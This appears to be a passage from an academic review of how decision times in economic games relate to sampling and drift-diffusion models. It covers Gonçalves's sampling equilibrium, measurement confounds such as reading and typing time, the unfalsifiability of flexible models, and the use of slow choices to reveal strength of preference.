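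Suppose now that opponents play 1 with probability 0.7, so that 1 is the better choice. The sampling can go four ways:

| Observations | Probability | Number | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.490 | 2 | 1 |
| One of each, then 1 | 0.294 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0.090 | 2 | 0 |
| One of each, then 0 | 0.126 | 3 | 0 |

The rows for each choice add up to a probability of 0.784 that she picks 1 and 0.216 that she picks 0. When she picks 1, the average number of observations is (2 × 0.490 + 3 × 0.294)/0.784, or 2.38. When she picks 0, it is (2 × 0.090 + 3 × 0.126)/0.216, or 2.58. She takes longer on average to choose the rarer action, though nothing about action 0 makes it harder to choose. Two 0s in a row are unusual when opponents mostly play 1, so a larger share of her 0 choices come after a split.

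We can also group the rows by the number of observations. She stops after two with probability 0.58, and then picks the better action in 0.49/0.58 of cases, or 84%. She stops after three with probability 0.42, and then picks the better action in 0.294/0.42 of cases, or 70%. The player applies the same rule every time, and that rule makes accuracy decline with decision time and makes the rare action slower.

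She is also less confident in her choice when she stops after a longer sample. She thinks her chosen action has a 75% chance of matching after two observations and a 60% chance after three, and she would be indifferent at 50%. Her opponents play 1 exactly 70% of the time in both cases, so she is less confident only because the evidence she saw is more balanced.

Gonçalves proves a general version of this result for players whose priors are Beta distributions, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 that includes the uniform. The more observations a player has made, the closer her belief must be to the indifference point for her to continue, which corresponds to a shrinking boundary. As in the drift-diffusion model, the boundary would stay constant if she already knew how lopsided her opponents' choices were.

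### What a larger prize does

Gonçalves proves that when the payoff to an action rises, the player chooses it more often and faster, and chooses other actions less often and more slowly. The result for speed holds even though a larger payoff makes information more valuable, which would seem to favor slower choices. To see why, suppose that each observation costs 0.05x, which is too high for the best-of-three rule to be worthwhile. The player then makes one observation and copies it. If opponents play 1 with a frequency of 0.7, she picks 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in 30%.

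If her prize for matching on action 1 rises to 1.5x while the prize for matching on 0 stays at x, her indifference point falls from 50% to 40%. If her first observation is a 1, she stops and picks 1 as before. If it is a 0, she estimates the probability of a 1 at one third, which is close enough to 40% that a second observation is worth taking. She then picks 1 if she sees a 1, and 0 if she sees another 0. Overall, she picks 1 in 91% of cases and 0 in 9%. The larger prize makes her sample more only when she would otherwise have stopped and picked 0.

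This theorem uses "faster" in an unusual sense, to refer to the probability that the player has chosen the action by a given time. By the first observation, this probability is 70% for action 1 with either prize. By the second, it is 91% with the larger prize and 70% with the smaller one. But the larger prize also raises the average number of observations before a choice of 1 from 1 to 1.23, because the extra choices of 1 all come after the second observation. An analyst who compared average times could therefore reject the theory when it was true.

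Let this player be player 1, and let the opponent, player 2, earn x for mismatching. Player 2 has a uniform prior and a cost of 0.0225x, so she follows the best-of-three rule and picks the opposite of whichever action she sees twice. When player 1's two prizes are equal, both players pick each action half the time in equilibrium, and player 2 makes 2.5 observations on average whichever action she picks.

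With the larger prize, player 1 picks 1 unless her first two observations are both 0. Writing p and q for the frequencies with which players 1 and 2 pick action 1, the equilibrium conditions are

p = 1 − (1 − q)² and 1 − q = p²(3 − 2p)

The solution is p = 0.593 and q = 0.362. In the Nash equilibrium, p stays at 0.5 however large player 1's prize is, and q falls to 0.4. Experiments have repeatedly found that people pick an action more often when its payoff rises, even in games where Nash equilibrium rules this out. Economists call this the own-payoff effect. Other models can explain it too, notably quantal response equilibrium, in which players are less likely to make mistakes that lower their payoff more.

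The prediction about player 2's timing is new. Her payoffs have not changed, but she now sees more 1s in her samples. She picks 0, her best response to 1, 64% of the time. She averages 2.45 observations when she picks 0 and 2.54 when she picks the other action. Gonçalves calls this the opponent-payoff time effect in the first version of his paper. The gap in this example is less than a tenth of an observation, so an experimenter would need a lot of data to detect it in average times.

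### The test on the matching games

Friedman and Ward's experiment is a good test of this prediction because it varies only player 1's prize for matching on U and L (80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1 points). As the prize rises, player 2 should pick R, her best response to U, more often and faster.

Gonçalves looks at the rounds in which students did not state beliefs. For each version of the game, he plots the share of player 2's choices that had gone to R by each second, and the share that had gone to L. When player 1's prize is larger, the curves for R are higher and the curves for L are lower, as he predicts.

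The curves are ordered exactly as the theorem predicts, but this is weaker evidence about speed than it appears, because differences in choice frequencies alone could produce the same ordering. Each curve levels off at the overall frequency of its action, which for L rises from 27% in the 80-point version to 74% in the 1-point version. If decision times were unrelated to payoffs or choices, the curve for L would still be almost three times as high in the 1-point version at every second. Dividing each curve by its final height would isolate speed, but the theorem makes no general prediction about the result.

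The second test uses the rounds with stated beliefs. Gonçalves regresses the distance between each stated belief and the player's indifference point, in percentage points, on the natural logarithm of the decision time. The regression allows for a different average distance in each role and each version of the game. The coefficient is −2.96 (standard error 0.79, 3,300 observations), so doubling the decision time goes with a belief about 2 percentage points closer to indifference, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 3 points. In separate regressions for each role, doubling the decision time goes with a belief 2.6 points closer for player 1 and 1.4 points closer for player 2, and both coefficients are significant at the 5% level.

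The effect is in the predicted direction but is small compared with the 23-point average range in a student's repeated beliefs about one game. The regression's R-squared is 0.18, which includes the variation explained by differences between roles and games. Judging by the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error, decision time probably explains less than 1% of the variation that remains after accounting for those differences.

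The estimate may also be less precise than it looks, because the standard errors treat the 3,300 observations as independent even though they come from 110 students who each stated 30 beliefs. The regression also doesn't compare each student with herself. If some students are generally slow and also tend to state beliefs near the indifference point, perhaps because they find the game confusing, the coefficient would be negative even if no student sampled anything. The distances also depend on the indifference points, which are uncertain for these students.

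Gonçalves introduces the curves with the condition "if one is to interpret stopping time as a proxy for decision time", so he assumes the link between the two and does not test it. He calls the results "suggestive evidence" and says he is not trying to fit the data or to show that his model outperforms others. The tests therefore leave open whether a different account would explain the same patterns equally well.

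### Do beliefs follow actual behavior?

Gonçalves also uses the stated beliefs to check the assumption that players sample what opponents really do. He predicts that when player 1's prize rises, player 2 will believe U is more likely. He compares the distributions of player 2's beliefs between neighboring prizes, with 280 statements for each version of the game, and finds a significant shift in the predicted direction in all five comparisons.

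The size of the shift is a problem for the sampling explanation. Between the 10-point and 40-point versions, the cumulative distributions of beliefs differ by as much as 76 percentage points. Player 1's actual behavior changed far less. Gonçalves estimates that students in that role picked U about a third of the time when the prize was smallest and only about half the time at 80 points. Even if the true frequency of U rose all the way from a third to a half, the beliefs of a player using the best-of-three rule would shift by at most 24 points on the same measure. She would need dozens of observations for her beliefs to shift as much as the students' beliefs did.

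The largest shift comes as player 1's prize for matching on U passes 20 points, which is her prize for matching on D. Students in the role of player 2 may have reasoned that player 1 would choose the action with the larger prize, without recalling how anyone had behaved. They may instead have sampled from memories or imagined cases in which people chase large prizes, which would preserve the sampling account. But then the samples would not come from the opponents' actual behavior, and the equilibrium condition would no longer hold.

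Friedman and Ward report a similar bias. Students correctly anticipated how behavior would change from one game to another, but their beliefs were poorly calibrated. Friedman and Ward attribute both the bias and the randomness in beliefs to how salient the payoffs are. They argue that a conspicuous payoff of one's own makes a player think more strategically, and as support they report that player 1 students scored much higher on a separate measure of strategic sophistication. Roles were assigned randomly, so experience in the role seems to have caused the difference. They also note that sampling from memory or several other processes could produce random beliefs, and they do not try to distinguish among them.

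Their analysis shows another gap in the sampling model. They estimate how each student would have played with steady beliefs, and how she would have played if she had always acted on her beliefs without error. On average, removing either source of randomness made the predictions about equally bad. Gonçalves's model includes only the randomness in beliefs, so it leaves out a source that matters about as much. A slow choice might therefore reflect trouble acting on a belief as well as trouble forming one.

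### When beliefs and preferences feed each other

Golman, Bhatia and Kane (2019), in *The Dual Accumulator Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making*, propose a sampling model that does not require equilibrium. The player has no access to her opponents' real behavior. She imagines what an opponent might do, and what she imagines changes as her own preferences form.

She keeps a running total for each of her own actions, which represents how much she likes it, and one for each of the opponent's actions, which represents how much she thinks the opponent likes it. All the totals start at zero. Each round of deliberation has four steps:

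1. She samples one of the opponent's actions, with higher totals making an action more likely to come up.
2. She adds to each of her own totals the payoff that her action would earn against the sampled one.
3. She samples one of her own actions, again favoring those with higher totals.
4. She adds to each of the opponent's totals the payoff that the opponent's action would earn against hers.

After T rounds, she takes the action with the highest total. The probability of sampling an action with total A is proportional to exp(λA), where λ controls how strongly sampling favors the leading action. Actions that stand out for reasons unrelated to payoffs, such as a distinctive label, can get a bonus in this formula.

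In the 80-point matching game, with λ at 0.01, player 1 is equally likely to imagine L or R in the first round. If she imagines L, her total for U rises to 80 and her total for D stays at zero, so she samples U in the third step with probability 69%. If she samples U, the total for R rises to 20, because player 2 would earn 20 by answering U with R. In the next round, player 1 then imagines R with probability 55%. Her attraction to the 80 has made her expect the opponent to avoid L. This resembles the reasoning that Friedman and Ward attribute to player 1.

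Player 1's totals include the payoffs from every round, even those before her beliefs shifted. Her choice can therefore lag behind her current beliefs about the opponent and need not be a best response to them. This model can easily produce a mismatch between stated beliefs and actions, which Gonçalves's model cannot.

The models also differ in what determines when a player stops. In Gonçalves's model, the same player in the same game stops early or late depending on the sample she happens to see. Golman and colleagues treat T as a time limit set from outside, so, as under the stop-after-ten rule, the length of deliberation carries no information about how balanced the player's evidence was. T can differ between people and with time pressure, but nothing in the model explains why one person would be quick in one round and slow in the next round of the same game.

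A longer T allows more steps of strategic reasoning. Golman and colleagues illustrate this with the traveler's dilemma. Two travelers each claim between $20 and $90 for identical lost items, in steps of $10. The airline pays both the lower claim, then adds a bonus of between $10 and $20 for the lower claimant and subtracts the same amount for the higher one. Each traveler does best by claiming $10 less than the other, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim $20, though people in experiments usually claim much more. In the model, the high claims build up large totals first. Once the player often imagines her opponent making a high claim, the total for the claim just below it starts to catch up. Each further step of undercutting takes more rounds, so claims fall as T rises.

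Golman and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Rubinstein, which found that people who made the lowest claim took longer to decide than those who made the highest, with no clear pattern in between. This only partly supports their model, which does not account for people who make the highest claim. Their simulations of a hide-and-seek game show no clear relation between T and the action chosen, so the model does not link slow thinking to one kind of choice in every game. It predicts that time pressure will make choices noisier and less sophisticated.

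The main test of the model used choices alone. Golman and colleagues took data on 48 people who each played 12 games with three actions per player, and predicted each choice from the same person's choices in the other games. The dual accumulator model had a mean squared error of 0.178, compared with 0.200 for the next-best model, a version of level-k reasoning with random errors, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Golman and colleagues also estimated T from the choices, getting values from 1 to 48 rounds, but did not compare these estimates with recorded times. They suspect some overfitting because each person made only 12 choices.

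They acknowledge that a threshold on the totals "might provide a better account" of reaction times than a fixed limit. They avoided one because the totals grow with the payoffs, so a player with the same threshold in every game would decide sooner in games with larger payoffs. A threshold would make the length of deliberation depend on the evidence, as it does in Gonçalves's model, which could explain why the same student is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. Gonçalves's model predicts that a student will be slower in rounds where her belief is closer to indifference, while a fixed limit implies no such pattern. An analyst could test this prediction with Friedman and Ward's repeated belief statements.

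## What the clock records besides sampling

An analyst testing whether students slow down near the indifference point has only their recorded times, which include time not spent weighing U against D. In psychology, this non-decision time is fairly simple. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice* (2025), which fits the drift-diffusion model to choices between rewards, treats it as time for visual encoding and movement, roughly seeing the options and pressing a key. A player in a game also has to read a payoff table and understand the rules, and she may have decided before the table appears.

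Time not spent sampling cancels out when one option's average decision time is subtracted from another's, provided that it has the same average for every option. If it is longer for people who choose one of the options, it biases the comparison.

### Where the other seconds go

Some options can require more reading than others. A player who cares only about her own payoff can skip everyone else's numbers, while a player who wants to be fair has to look at them. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann point out that generous choices could therefore take longer in total even if generosity is the more intuitive response. Reading is part of reaching the decision, but it is not sampling in the drift-diffusion sense.

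Time spent understanding the rules is a problem if confused players tend to choose one option, such as the middle of a contribution scale, because that option's average decision time then reflects their rereading or giving up. Comprehension questions help because players work through some of their confusion on an earlier screen.

Computing takes time even when a player samples no noisy evidence. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann describe a way to rank decision rules by how many elementary operations they need, such as looking up a number, adding two numbers or comparing them. In the 80-point matching game, a player 1 who picks the row with the largest number chooses U after few operations, while one who thinks through player 2's reaction to the 80 needs more operations and chooses D. D choices would be slower on average in a group with both kinds of player, even though neither kind sampled anything.

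Distraction probably doesn't favor one option, but it produces a few very long times, which can shift an average by chance. In many sessions nobody moves on until the slowest player has answered, so a player may hurry to avoid holding up the group, or take her time because she would have to wait anyway. Either response changes when she stops sampling. The wait itself adds non-sampling time to the record only if the software keeps counting after she has responded. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann suspect that such implicit time pressure, which can also come from the session length stated in a recruitment notice, explains some contradictory results. They suggest letting people who finish early do something enjoyable, such as surf the internet.

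A decision made before the choice page appears is harder to detect. Suppose one player thinks for 25 seconds, 20 of them during the instructions, and another thinks for 15 seconds, all on the choice page. The software records 5 seconds for the first player and 15 for the second, which reverses their order. If people who favor one option tend to settle on it early, choices of that option will look fast.

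The timing equipment matters much less. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report a comparison in which light sensors on the screen gave times about half a second shorter than z-Tree, the most popular software for economic experiments. Such an error affects all options about equally, and they consider z-Tree accurate enough for most comparisons between treatments.

### A false difference from typing

Suppose 200 people play a public goods game once. Half keep all their money and half contribute some. Both groups sample for 8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. Keeping everything takes one click on a default button, which adds 1.5 seconds. Contributing means selecting a box, typing an amount and confirming it, which adds 4 seconds.

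The recorded averages are 9.5 seconds for keeping and 12 seconds for contributing. The standard error of the difference is about 1.1 seconds, so the difference is statistically significant, and an analyst might well conclude that selfishness is intuitive. If the default button had been "contribute everything", the same people's decision times could have supported the opposite conclusion.

Taking logarithms doesn't solve this problem. Typing makes the recorded time 71% longer than clicking for someone who samples for 2 seconds (6 seconds against 3.5), but only 12% longer for someone who samples for 20 seconds. Logarithms therefore give the typing effect more weight among people who sample briefly. A better remedy is to require the same movement for every option and randomize the positions of the buttons. Experimenters can also measure the response effort directly by timing people as they enter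 a number dictated to them.

Perception experiments mostly avoid these difficulties. Their response times are often in the hundreds of milliseconds, there is nothing to read, and the two responses are usually equally easy movements. Each observer also makes many choices, so researchers can estimate the remainder from that person's own fastest responses. In a game that people play once, 15 seconds from one player could be 12 seconds of sampling and 3 of reading, or the reverse, and researchers cannot tell which from the rest of the record. Half a second for a mouse click hardly matters in an 18-second decision, but reading and calculation can also take longer in longer decisions, so longer times do not make the whole remainder negligible.

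### The choice page of a distribution game

*When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* shows how much depends on when the clock starts. In groups of four, each person chose one of three ways to divide 96 points. Choice A gave the chooser 30 points and the poorest member 6, choice B gave 27 and 9, and choice C gave 24 and 12. Choosing C instead of A cost the chooser 18 euro cents, and only if the computer picked that person's decision to count.

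Participants saw the options in the instructions, which an experimenter read aloud, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they reached the choice page. The recorded time covers only that final page, so it excludes most of the reading and much of the confusion, which is an advantage over timing the whole task. However, people could decide before the clock started, as someone who took 3 seconds probably did.

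The study finds no overall relation between time and generosity, but the relation varies with perspective taking, the tendency to adopt other people's points of view, which participants reported in a questionnaire. Among people one standard deviation above average in perspective taking, an additional 10 seconds went with a choice 0.04 points less generous, on a scale where A counts as 1 and C as 3. Among people one standard deviation below average, it went with a choice 0.05 points more generous, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

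The study proposes that perspective takers see the effects on others at once, and that further thought draws their attention to the cost to themselves. The same pattern could arise if perspective takers who favored C tended to settle on it during the instructions. They would then click quickly, while those who were still undecided afterward would be slower and less uniformly generous. The study acknowledges that its decision times cannot identify the process behind them. The evidence is also not very strong, because the analysis of times was not preregistered and a test designed for data from only 17 sessions gives p-values of 0.07 and 0.08.

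### Skewed, trimmed and missing times

Half of the decision times in this experiment lie between about 10 and 22 seconds, but 11% exceed 30 seconds. The distribution is so skewed that even the order of the options by decision time depends on the summary statistic used.

| Choice | People | Mean (seconds) | Median (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (least generous) | 177 | 19.1 | 13 | 20.6 |
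| B | 146 | 18.8 | 15 | 14.1 |
| C (most generous) | 202 | 17.9 | 15 | 13.4 |

The selfish choice, A, has the highest mean decision time but the lowest median, because more of the people who chose it were quick but a few were extremely slow. The difference of 1.3 seconds between the means of A and C has a standard error of about 1.8 seconds, so it is not evidence of a real difference. If the slowest person, who took 168 seconds, chose A, dropping that observation would remove about two-thirds of the gap.

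Analysts often take logarithms of decision times, which shortens the long tail and makes the comparison closer to one of medians. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann mention this and other remedies, including medians, but warn against comparing medians between conditions with different numbers of observations, because the median of a small skewed sample is biased. The choice also depends on the theory being tested. The drift-diffusion formula gives the mean stopping time, so an analyst who tests it with medians or logarithms has to work out what the model predicts for those.

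Trimming, which discards times beyond some limit, is riskier. Sampling models predict a long right tail, so many of the slowest responses may be genuine stopping times. A 30-second cutoff would also remove more observations from an option with a thick tail, making that option look faster. Very short times can come from people who guess without reading, but in this distribution game they can also come from people who decided early.

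Winsorizing is gentler because it replaces extreme values with less extreme ones and keeps the observations. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* winsorizes at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which changes only 7 of 525 times. Even so, the coefficient for how the link between time and generosity varies with perspective taking grows by about 40%, from −0.064 to −0.090. It keeps its sign and remains statistically significant, but its size depends on how the analyst treats a few extreme times.

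Decision times are also missing for 124 people who made a choice in the distribution game, all of them in five sessions. This is fairly harmless, because the times are missing for whole sessions rather than for unusually slow people. Those without times were slightly more generous, averaging 2.19 against 2.05, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Missing responses are a bigger problem when an experimenter imposes a deadline, because dropping people who failed to answer in time selects for speed and for whatever choices go with it.

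### Watching what players look at

Other measurements can show some of what happened during the recorded seconds. An eye tracker can show whether a player studied the payoffs or looked away, and whether she ever looked at her opponent's payoffs. Devetag and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, found that in games with three actions per player, the time people spent looking at each payoff predicted their choices and how strategically they reasoned. Such data could reveal that one option involved more reading than another. They cannot show everything a sampling model needs, because a player recalling how others behaved in similar games may be looking at nothing in particular.

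In *Planned vs. Actual Attention*, Avoyan, Ribeiro, Schotter and colleagues showed people pairs of games with two actions per player and gave them ten seconds to say how they would divide a fixed amount of time between the two games. The same people then played both games without a time limit while an eye tracker measured how they divided their attention. The planned and actual divisions differed. A sampling model predicts some mismatch, because a player who stops when the evidence is strong enough can't know beforehand when that will be. Systematic mismatches are harder to reconcile with optimal sampling, because a player with correct expectations should be right on average about which game will take longer.

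Spiliopoulos and Ortmann recommend collecting measures of this kind alongside times, though they caution that these measures intrude on subjects more than timing does and may change behavior. They also want experiments that vary both time pressure and difficulty, statistical models that allow for different types of people, and tests of how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to. Above all, they ask economists to use models that describe the decision process and predict choices and times together. Of the 52 studies of games they found, 48% relied on dual-system accounts, which contrast fast intuition with slow deliberation. Researchers mostly used these accounts just to label choices.

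Researchers have since taken up some of this advice. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2019) applies the drift-diffusion model to times in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) fits the model to each person's choices and times in the same game, with cooperation at one boundary and defection at the other. It uses the software package DstarM, which removes non-decision time without assuming a shape for its distribution but does assume that the distribution is the same for the responses being compared. Unequal typing would violate that assumption. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* still takes the older approach, relating choices to times by regression without modeling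 how the times arise.

### Fitting any data

A model that predicts both choices and times should be easier to refute than one that predicts only choices. But sampling models can become impossible to refute if the analyst leaves enough of their parts unrestricted.

Suppose the boundaries are +1 for U and −1 for D, there is no noise, and the drift can differ from one choice to the next. A choice of U after 5 seconds then corresponds to a drift of 0.2, because evidence that rises by 0.2 per second reaches 1 after 5 seconds. A choice of D after 10 seconds corresponds to a drift of −0.1. We can translate any set of choices and times into a list of drifts this way, so the model fits perfectly whether the slow choices are accurate or inaccurate, generous or selfish. Adding noise back barely changes this, since we can make the boundaries and drifts so large that the noise has no visible effect.

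Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, proved that the drift-diffusion model can match any pattern of choice frequencies and times if the drift may vary in any way between trials, and that the same is true of a related model in which evidence grows linearly. The predictions of these models therefore come from assumptions that researchers had tended to treat as technical details, such as a normal distribution of drifts. Comparing conditions helps only if the analyst also restricts what may change between them, for example by assuming that telling people to hurry lowers the boundary without changing the drifts, an assumption Jones and Dzhafarov regard as questionable.

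Letting the running total of evidence follow any path within a single choice has the same effect. For each recorded choice, the total can stay near zero until just before the recorded time, then climb to the boundary for that choice. This is formally a sampling model, but it only repeats the data.

The Gaussian assumption rules out such paths. In the drift-diffusion model, the change in total evidence over any short interval follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance do not depend on earlier changes, so the analyst cannot choose when the evidence moves. The link described earlier between accuracy and boundary height depends on the same assumption. If drifts are also normally distributed across trials, the analyst can describe them with a mean and a variance instead of an unlimited list of values.

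A defender of the drift-diffusion model can reasonably reply that nobody fits the unrestricted version. The assumption that changes within a choice are normally distributed also has a good argument behind it, because the sum of many small independent pieces of evidence is approximately normal. That argument is weaker for a player who recalls two or three past opponents and stops, and it gives no reason to expect drifts to be normally distributed across trials.

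A model may fit the data well without describing how the player decides. Suppose a player examines one piece of evidence at a time and acts on the first that strikes her as decisive, without keeping a running total. On an easy problem, each piece has a 30% chance of decisively favoring the better option and a 5% chance of decisively favoring the worse one. She is right 86% of the time and needs 2.9 pieces on average. On a hard problem, where the chances are 15% and 10%, she is right 60% of the time and needs 4 pieces on average. She is slower and less accurate on the hard problem, but within each problem she is equally accurate at every decision time. Both patterns also occur under a drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary. Her decision time reflects a stopping time, but an analyst would be wrong to read it as the time she needed to accumulate evidence.

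### A test that the model can fail

In *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020) keep the Gaussian assumption and a fixed drift for each problem but allow a boundary of almost any shape. They show that, under these assumptions, choices and decision times uniquely determine the drift and the boundary, and that some data are inconsistent with every such model.

Suppose one player faces the same problem many times, and let p(t) be the share of her choices at time t that go to the option she picks more often overall. With the noise s set to 1, the log odds ln(p(t)/(1 − p(t))) must equal 2m·b(t), where m is the drift and b(t) is the boundary. The choice shares therefore determine the product m·b(t) at each time, but not m and b(t) separately.

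To separate them, we can again use the fact that the average total at stopping equals the drift times the mean stopping time. Among choices at time t, the average total is (2p(t) − 1)·b(t). Replacing b(t) with the log odds divided by 2m gives

m = √( Ī / 2T̄ ) and b(t) = ln( p(t)/(1 − p(t)) ) / 2m

where T̄ is the mean time and Ī is the average of (2p(t) − 1)·ln(p(t)/(1 − p(t))) over all choices, a measure of how lopsided they are. If a player is right 88% of the time at every decision time and her mean time is 0.76, the formulas return a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1, as they should.

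The formulas use only accuracy and mean time to calculate the drift and boundary, so the rest of the distribution of times can test the model. A drift of 1 and a boundary of 1 imply that the times have a standard deviation of 0.58. If the player's times had a standard deviation of 0.2, the model would fail, even though it matched her accuracy and mean time exactly. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues estimate p(t) with a flexible regression, simulate stopping times from the implied drift and boundary, and check whether the simulated and recorded times differ by more than would be expected by chance.

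The model also fails if the option a player picks more often overall is the less frequent choice at any decision time, because the formula then gives a negative boundary. A starting-point bias could produce this reversal, but this version of the model doesn't include one.

Non-decision time, such as time spent reading and clicking, complicates the test. Suppose it adds one unit to each of the same player's recorded times. Her mean time becomes 1.76, and the formulas return a drift of 0.66 and a boundary of 1.52. She now looks more cautious and the problem looks harder, although neither has changed. The test could detect this mistake, because the wrong parameters imply some times below 1 and she has none. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues can extend their identification results to a constant non-decision time. If it varies randomly, they conjecture that the analyst cannot recover its distribution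 from the data without restricting the shape of the boundary. A rejection may therefore be due to irregular reading times rather than a failure of the sampling account.

Two more conditions apply to choices between goods. The boundary must be the same for every pair, and the drifts must add up: if the drift is 0.3 for apples over pears and 0.2 for pears over plums, it must be 0.5 for apples over plums. *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, by Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, uses similar structure. Its estimator uses the experimental data to recover boundaries, drifts and the values people place on the options, without separate ratings. To apply such a condition to games, an analyst would first need a theory of how the drift depends on payoffs and on beliefs about the opponent.

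The matching game is a difficult case for the test. Students in the role of player 1 chose U half the time in the 80-point version. If one student did so at every decision time, her revealed drift would be zero and the formula for the boundary would not apply. If she chose U more often when she decided quickly and D more often when she decided slowly, the model would fail. Friedman and Ward's data are too limited to distinguish these cases for any one student, because each student who stated beliefs made only seven choices in each version. Pooling students would provide enough observations but would bring back composition effects.

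### When the drift changes during a choice

The test also assumes that the drift stays the same throughout a choice, but in some sampling models it changes with the person's gaze. While she looks at option A, for example, she gives full weight to A's value and discounts B's. A common shortcut is to average the drift, weighted by how long she looked at each option, and then apply the formulas for a constant drift.

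Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* that the shortcut's estimates can converge on the wrong value as the amount of data grows. Their simplest example has one boundary at 1, and the evidence has a drift of 1 for half a unit of time and no drift afterwards. With 10,000 simulated times, the correct calculation estimates the initial drift at 0.996, while the shortcut estimates it at 2.606.

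The error arises because the average depends on when the person stopped, which depends partly on noise. Noise accounts for much of the progress of paths that reach the boundary late, so these paths should count as evidence of a weak drift. The shortcut treats them as if drift alone had moved them the whole distance. A drift that lasts half a unit would have to equal 2 to move the evidence to 1, so late arrivals pull the estimate toward 2, and early arrivals pull it even higher.

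Comparisons between groups can go wrong too, because the size of the error depends on other features of the groups. Liu and colleagues simulated two groups. The first discounted the option it wasn't looking at slightly more than the second did, and its members' ratings of the options were more spread out. They tested, at the 5% level, for a difference in the opposite direction. The shortcut found this false difference in 69 of 200 simulations and the correct method in none. When the groups differed in caution instead, the correct method detected a true difference in 72 of 200 simulations and the shortcut in 2. Liu and colleagues do not conclude that every earlier finding based on the shortcut is wrong.

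The same error could arise with eye-tracking data from games. As a player looks back and forth between her own payoffs and her opponent's, her drift may well change with each look. If an analyst keeps only the share of time she spent on each, two groups that differ in caution may appear to differ in how much they attend to the opponent.

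## Slow choices as a sign of near-indifference

The most successful use of decision times relies on only one prediction from sampling models, that people take longer to choose between options that are closer in value to them. A slower choice therefore suggests a weaker preference.

Decision times help most when it is hardest to infer the strength of a preference from choices alone. In the drift-diffusion model, mean decision time responds strongly to the drift mainly when a person nearly always picks the same option. Two such people may make identical choices, and only their decision times would show that one has the stronger preference.

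### Ranking people who chose the same option

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, asked whether this works with real people, who also differ in reading speed, caution and much else. They analyzed experiments on risk, delayed rewards and sharing money. They used all of each person's choices to estimate a preference, such as loss aversion (how much more a loss matters to someone than an equal gain). They then checked how well a few of the person's decision times predicted that estimate.

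In the simplest test, 61 people at Ohio State University faced the same first choice, between nothing for sure and a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. A person who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains is indifferent between the two. Forty-four people declined the coin flip, and from that choice alone, one can infer only that their loss aversion was probably above 1.6. Slower people in this group tended to be less loss averse, as estimated from all 30 of their choices, and so closer to indifference (rank correlation 0.43). The correlation was 0.41 among the 17 who accepted, but that group is too small for the result to be statistically significant.

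That is a lot to learn from one choice, though the ranking is still rough. If decision times and loss aversion are roughly jointly normal, the faster of two people who declined would be the more loss averse about 65% of the time.

Konovalov and Krajbich repeated the test with questions so lopsided that most people gave the same answer. They kept only the people who always gave the popular answer, between 19 and 26 in each case, and ranked them by median time. The first column of results below shows the rank correlations with the estimates based on choices. The other two columns show ordinary correlations for estimates that ignore choices.

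| Preference | Ranking people who chose alike | Drift-diffusion model, times only | Slowest tenth, times only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Impatience | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Dislike of having less than the other person | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Dislike of having more than the other person | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Decision times alone can show which option a person favored, but only when at least two are compared. Suppose two people each take 5 seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. If the later amount rises to $50, a patient person should choose faster and an impatient one more slowly.

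The simple "slowest tenth" method takes the slowest 10% of a person's choices, calculates the value of a trait, such as her degree of impatience, that would make her indifferent in each, and averages the results. It did better than the drift-diffusion model in all four cases. Fast choices can happen by chance at any strength of preference, but very slow choices rarely happen far from indifference, so the slow ones contain most of the information. The method can't detect extreme preferences, because the questions limit which indifference points it can average.

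### Choices that people later reverse

Someone who is close to indifferent should also be more likely to choose differently the next time. In two of the experiments, people answered every question twice. When they chose between money now and money later, their first answers took a median of 1.36 seconds if they later reversed them and 1.17 seconds if they repeated them. For gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds. Slower first choices were still more likely to change in regressions that accounted for differences between people and for the estimated difference in value between the options.

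Konovalov and Krajbich measured how unreliable slow choices are, which these medians do not show. They divided each person's choices at her own median time and counted how many in each half agreed with her estimated preferences. For gambles, 80% of slow choices and 89% of fast ones agreed. The figures were 71% and 79% for delayed rewards, and roughly 90% and 95% for sharing money. Most slow choices still went the way the person's other choices would predict, so slow choices should not be treated as random.

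### Finding a player's switching point

Participants in these experiments did not have to predict what another person would do. Schotter and Trevino (2021), in *Is response time predictive of choice?*, applied the same idea to a global game, a coordination game in which payoffs depend on an unknown state of the world. Each player sees only a noisy private signal of that state.

In their version, the state was a number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 50. Two players each received a signal, usually within a point or two of the state, and chose between a safe action, which paid nothing, and a risky action, which cost 18 points. The risky action paid the value of the state if the state was at least 100, or if it was between 0 and 100 and the partner also took the risk. A player should therefore play safe after low signals and take the risk after high ones.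 She is indifferent at the threshold signal where she switches, so she should be slowest to decide there.

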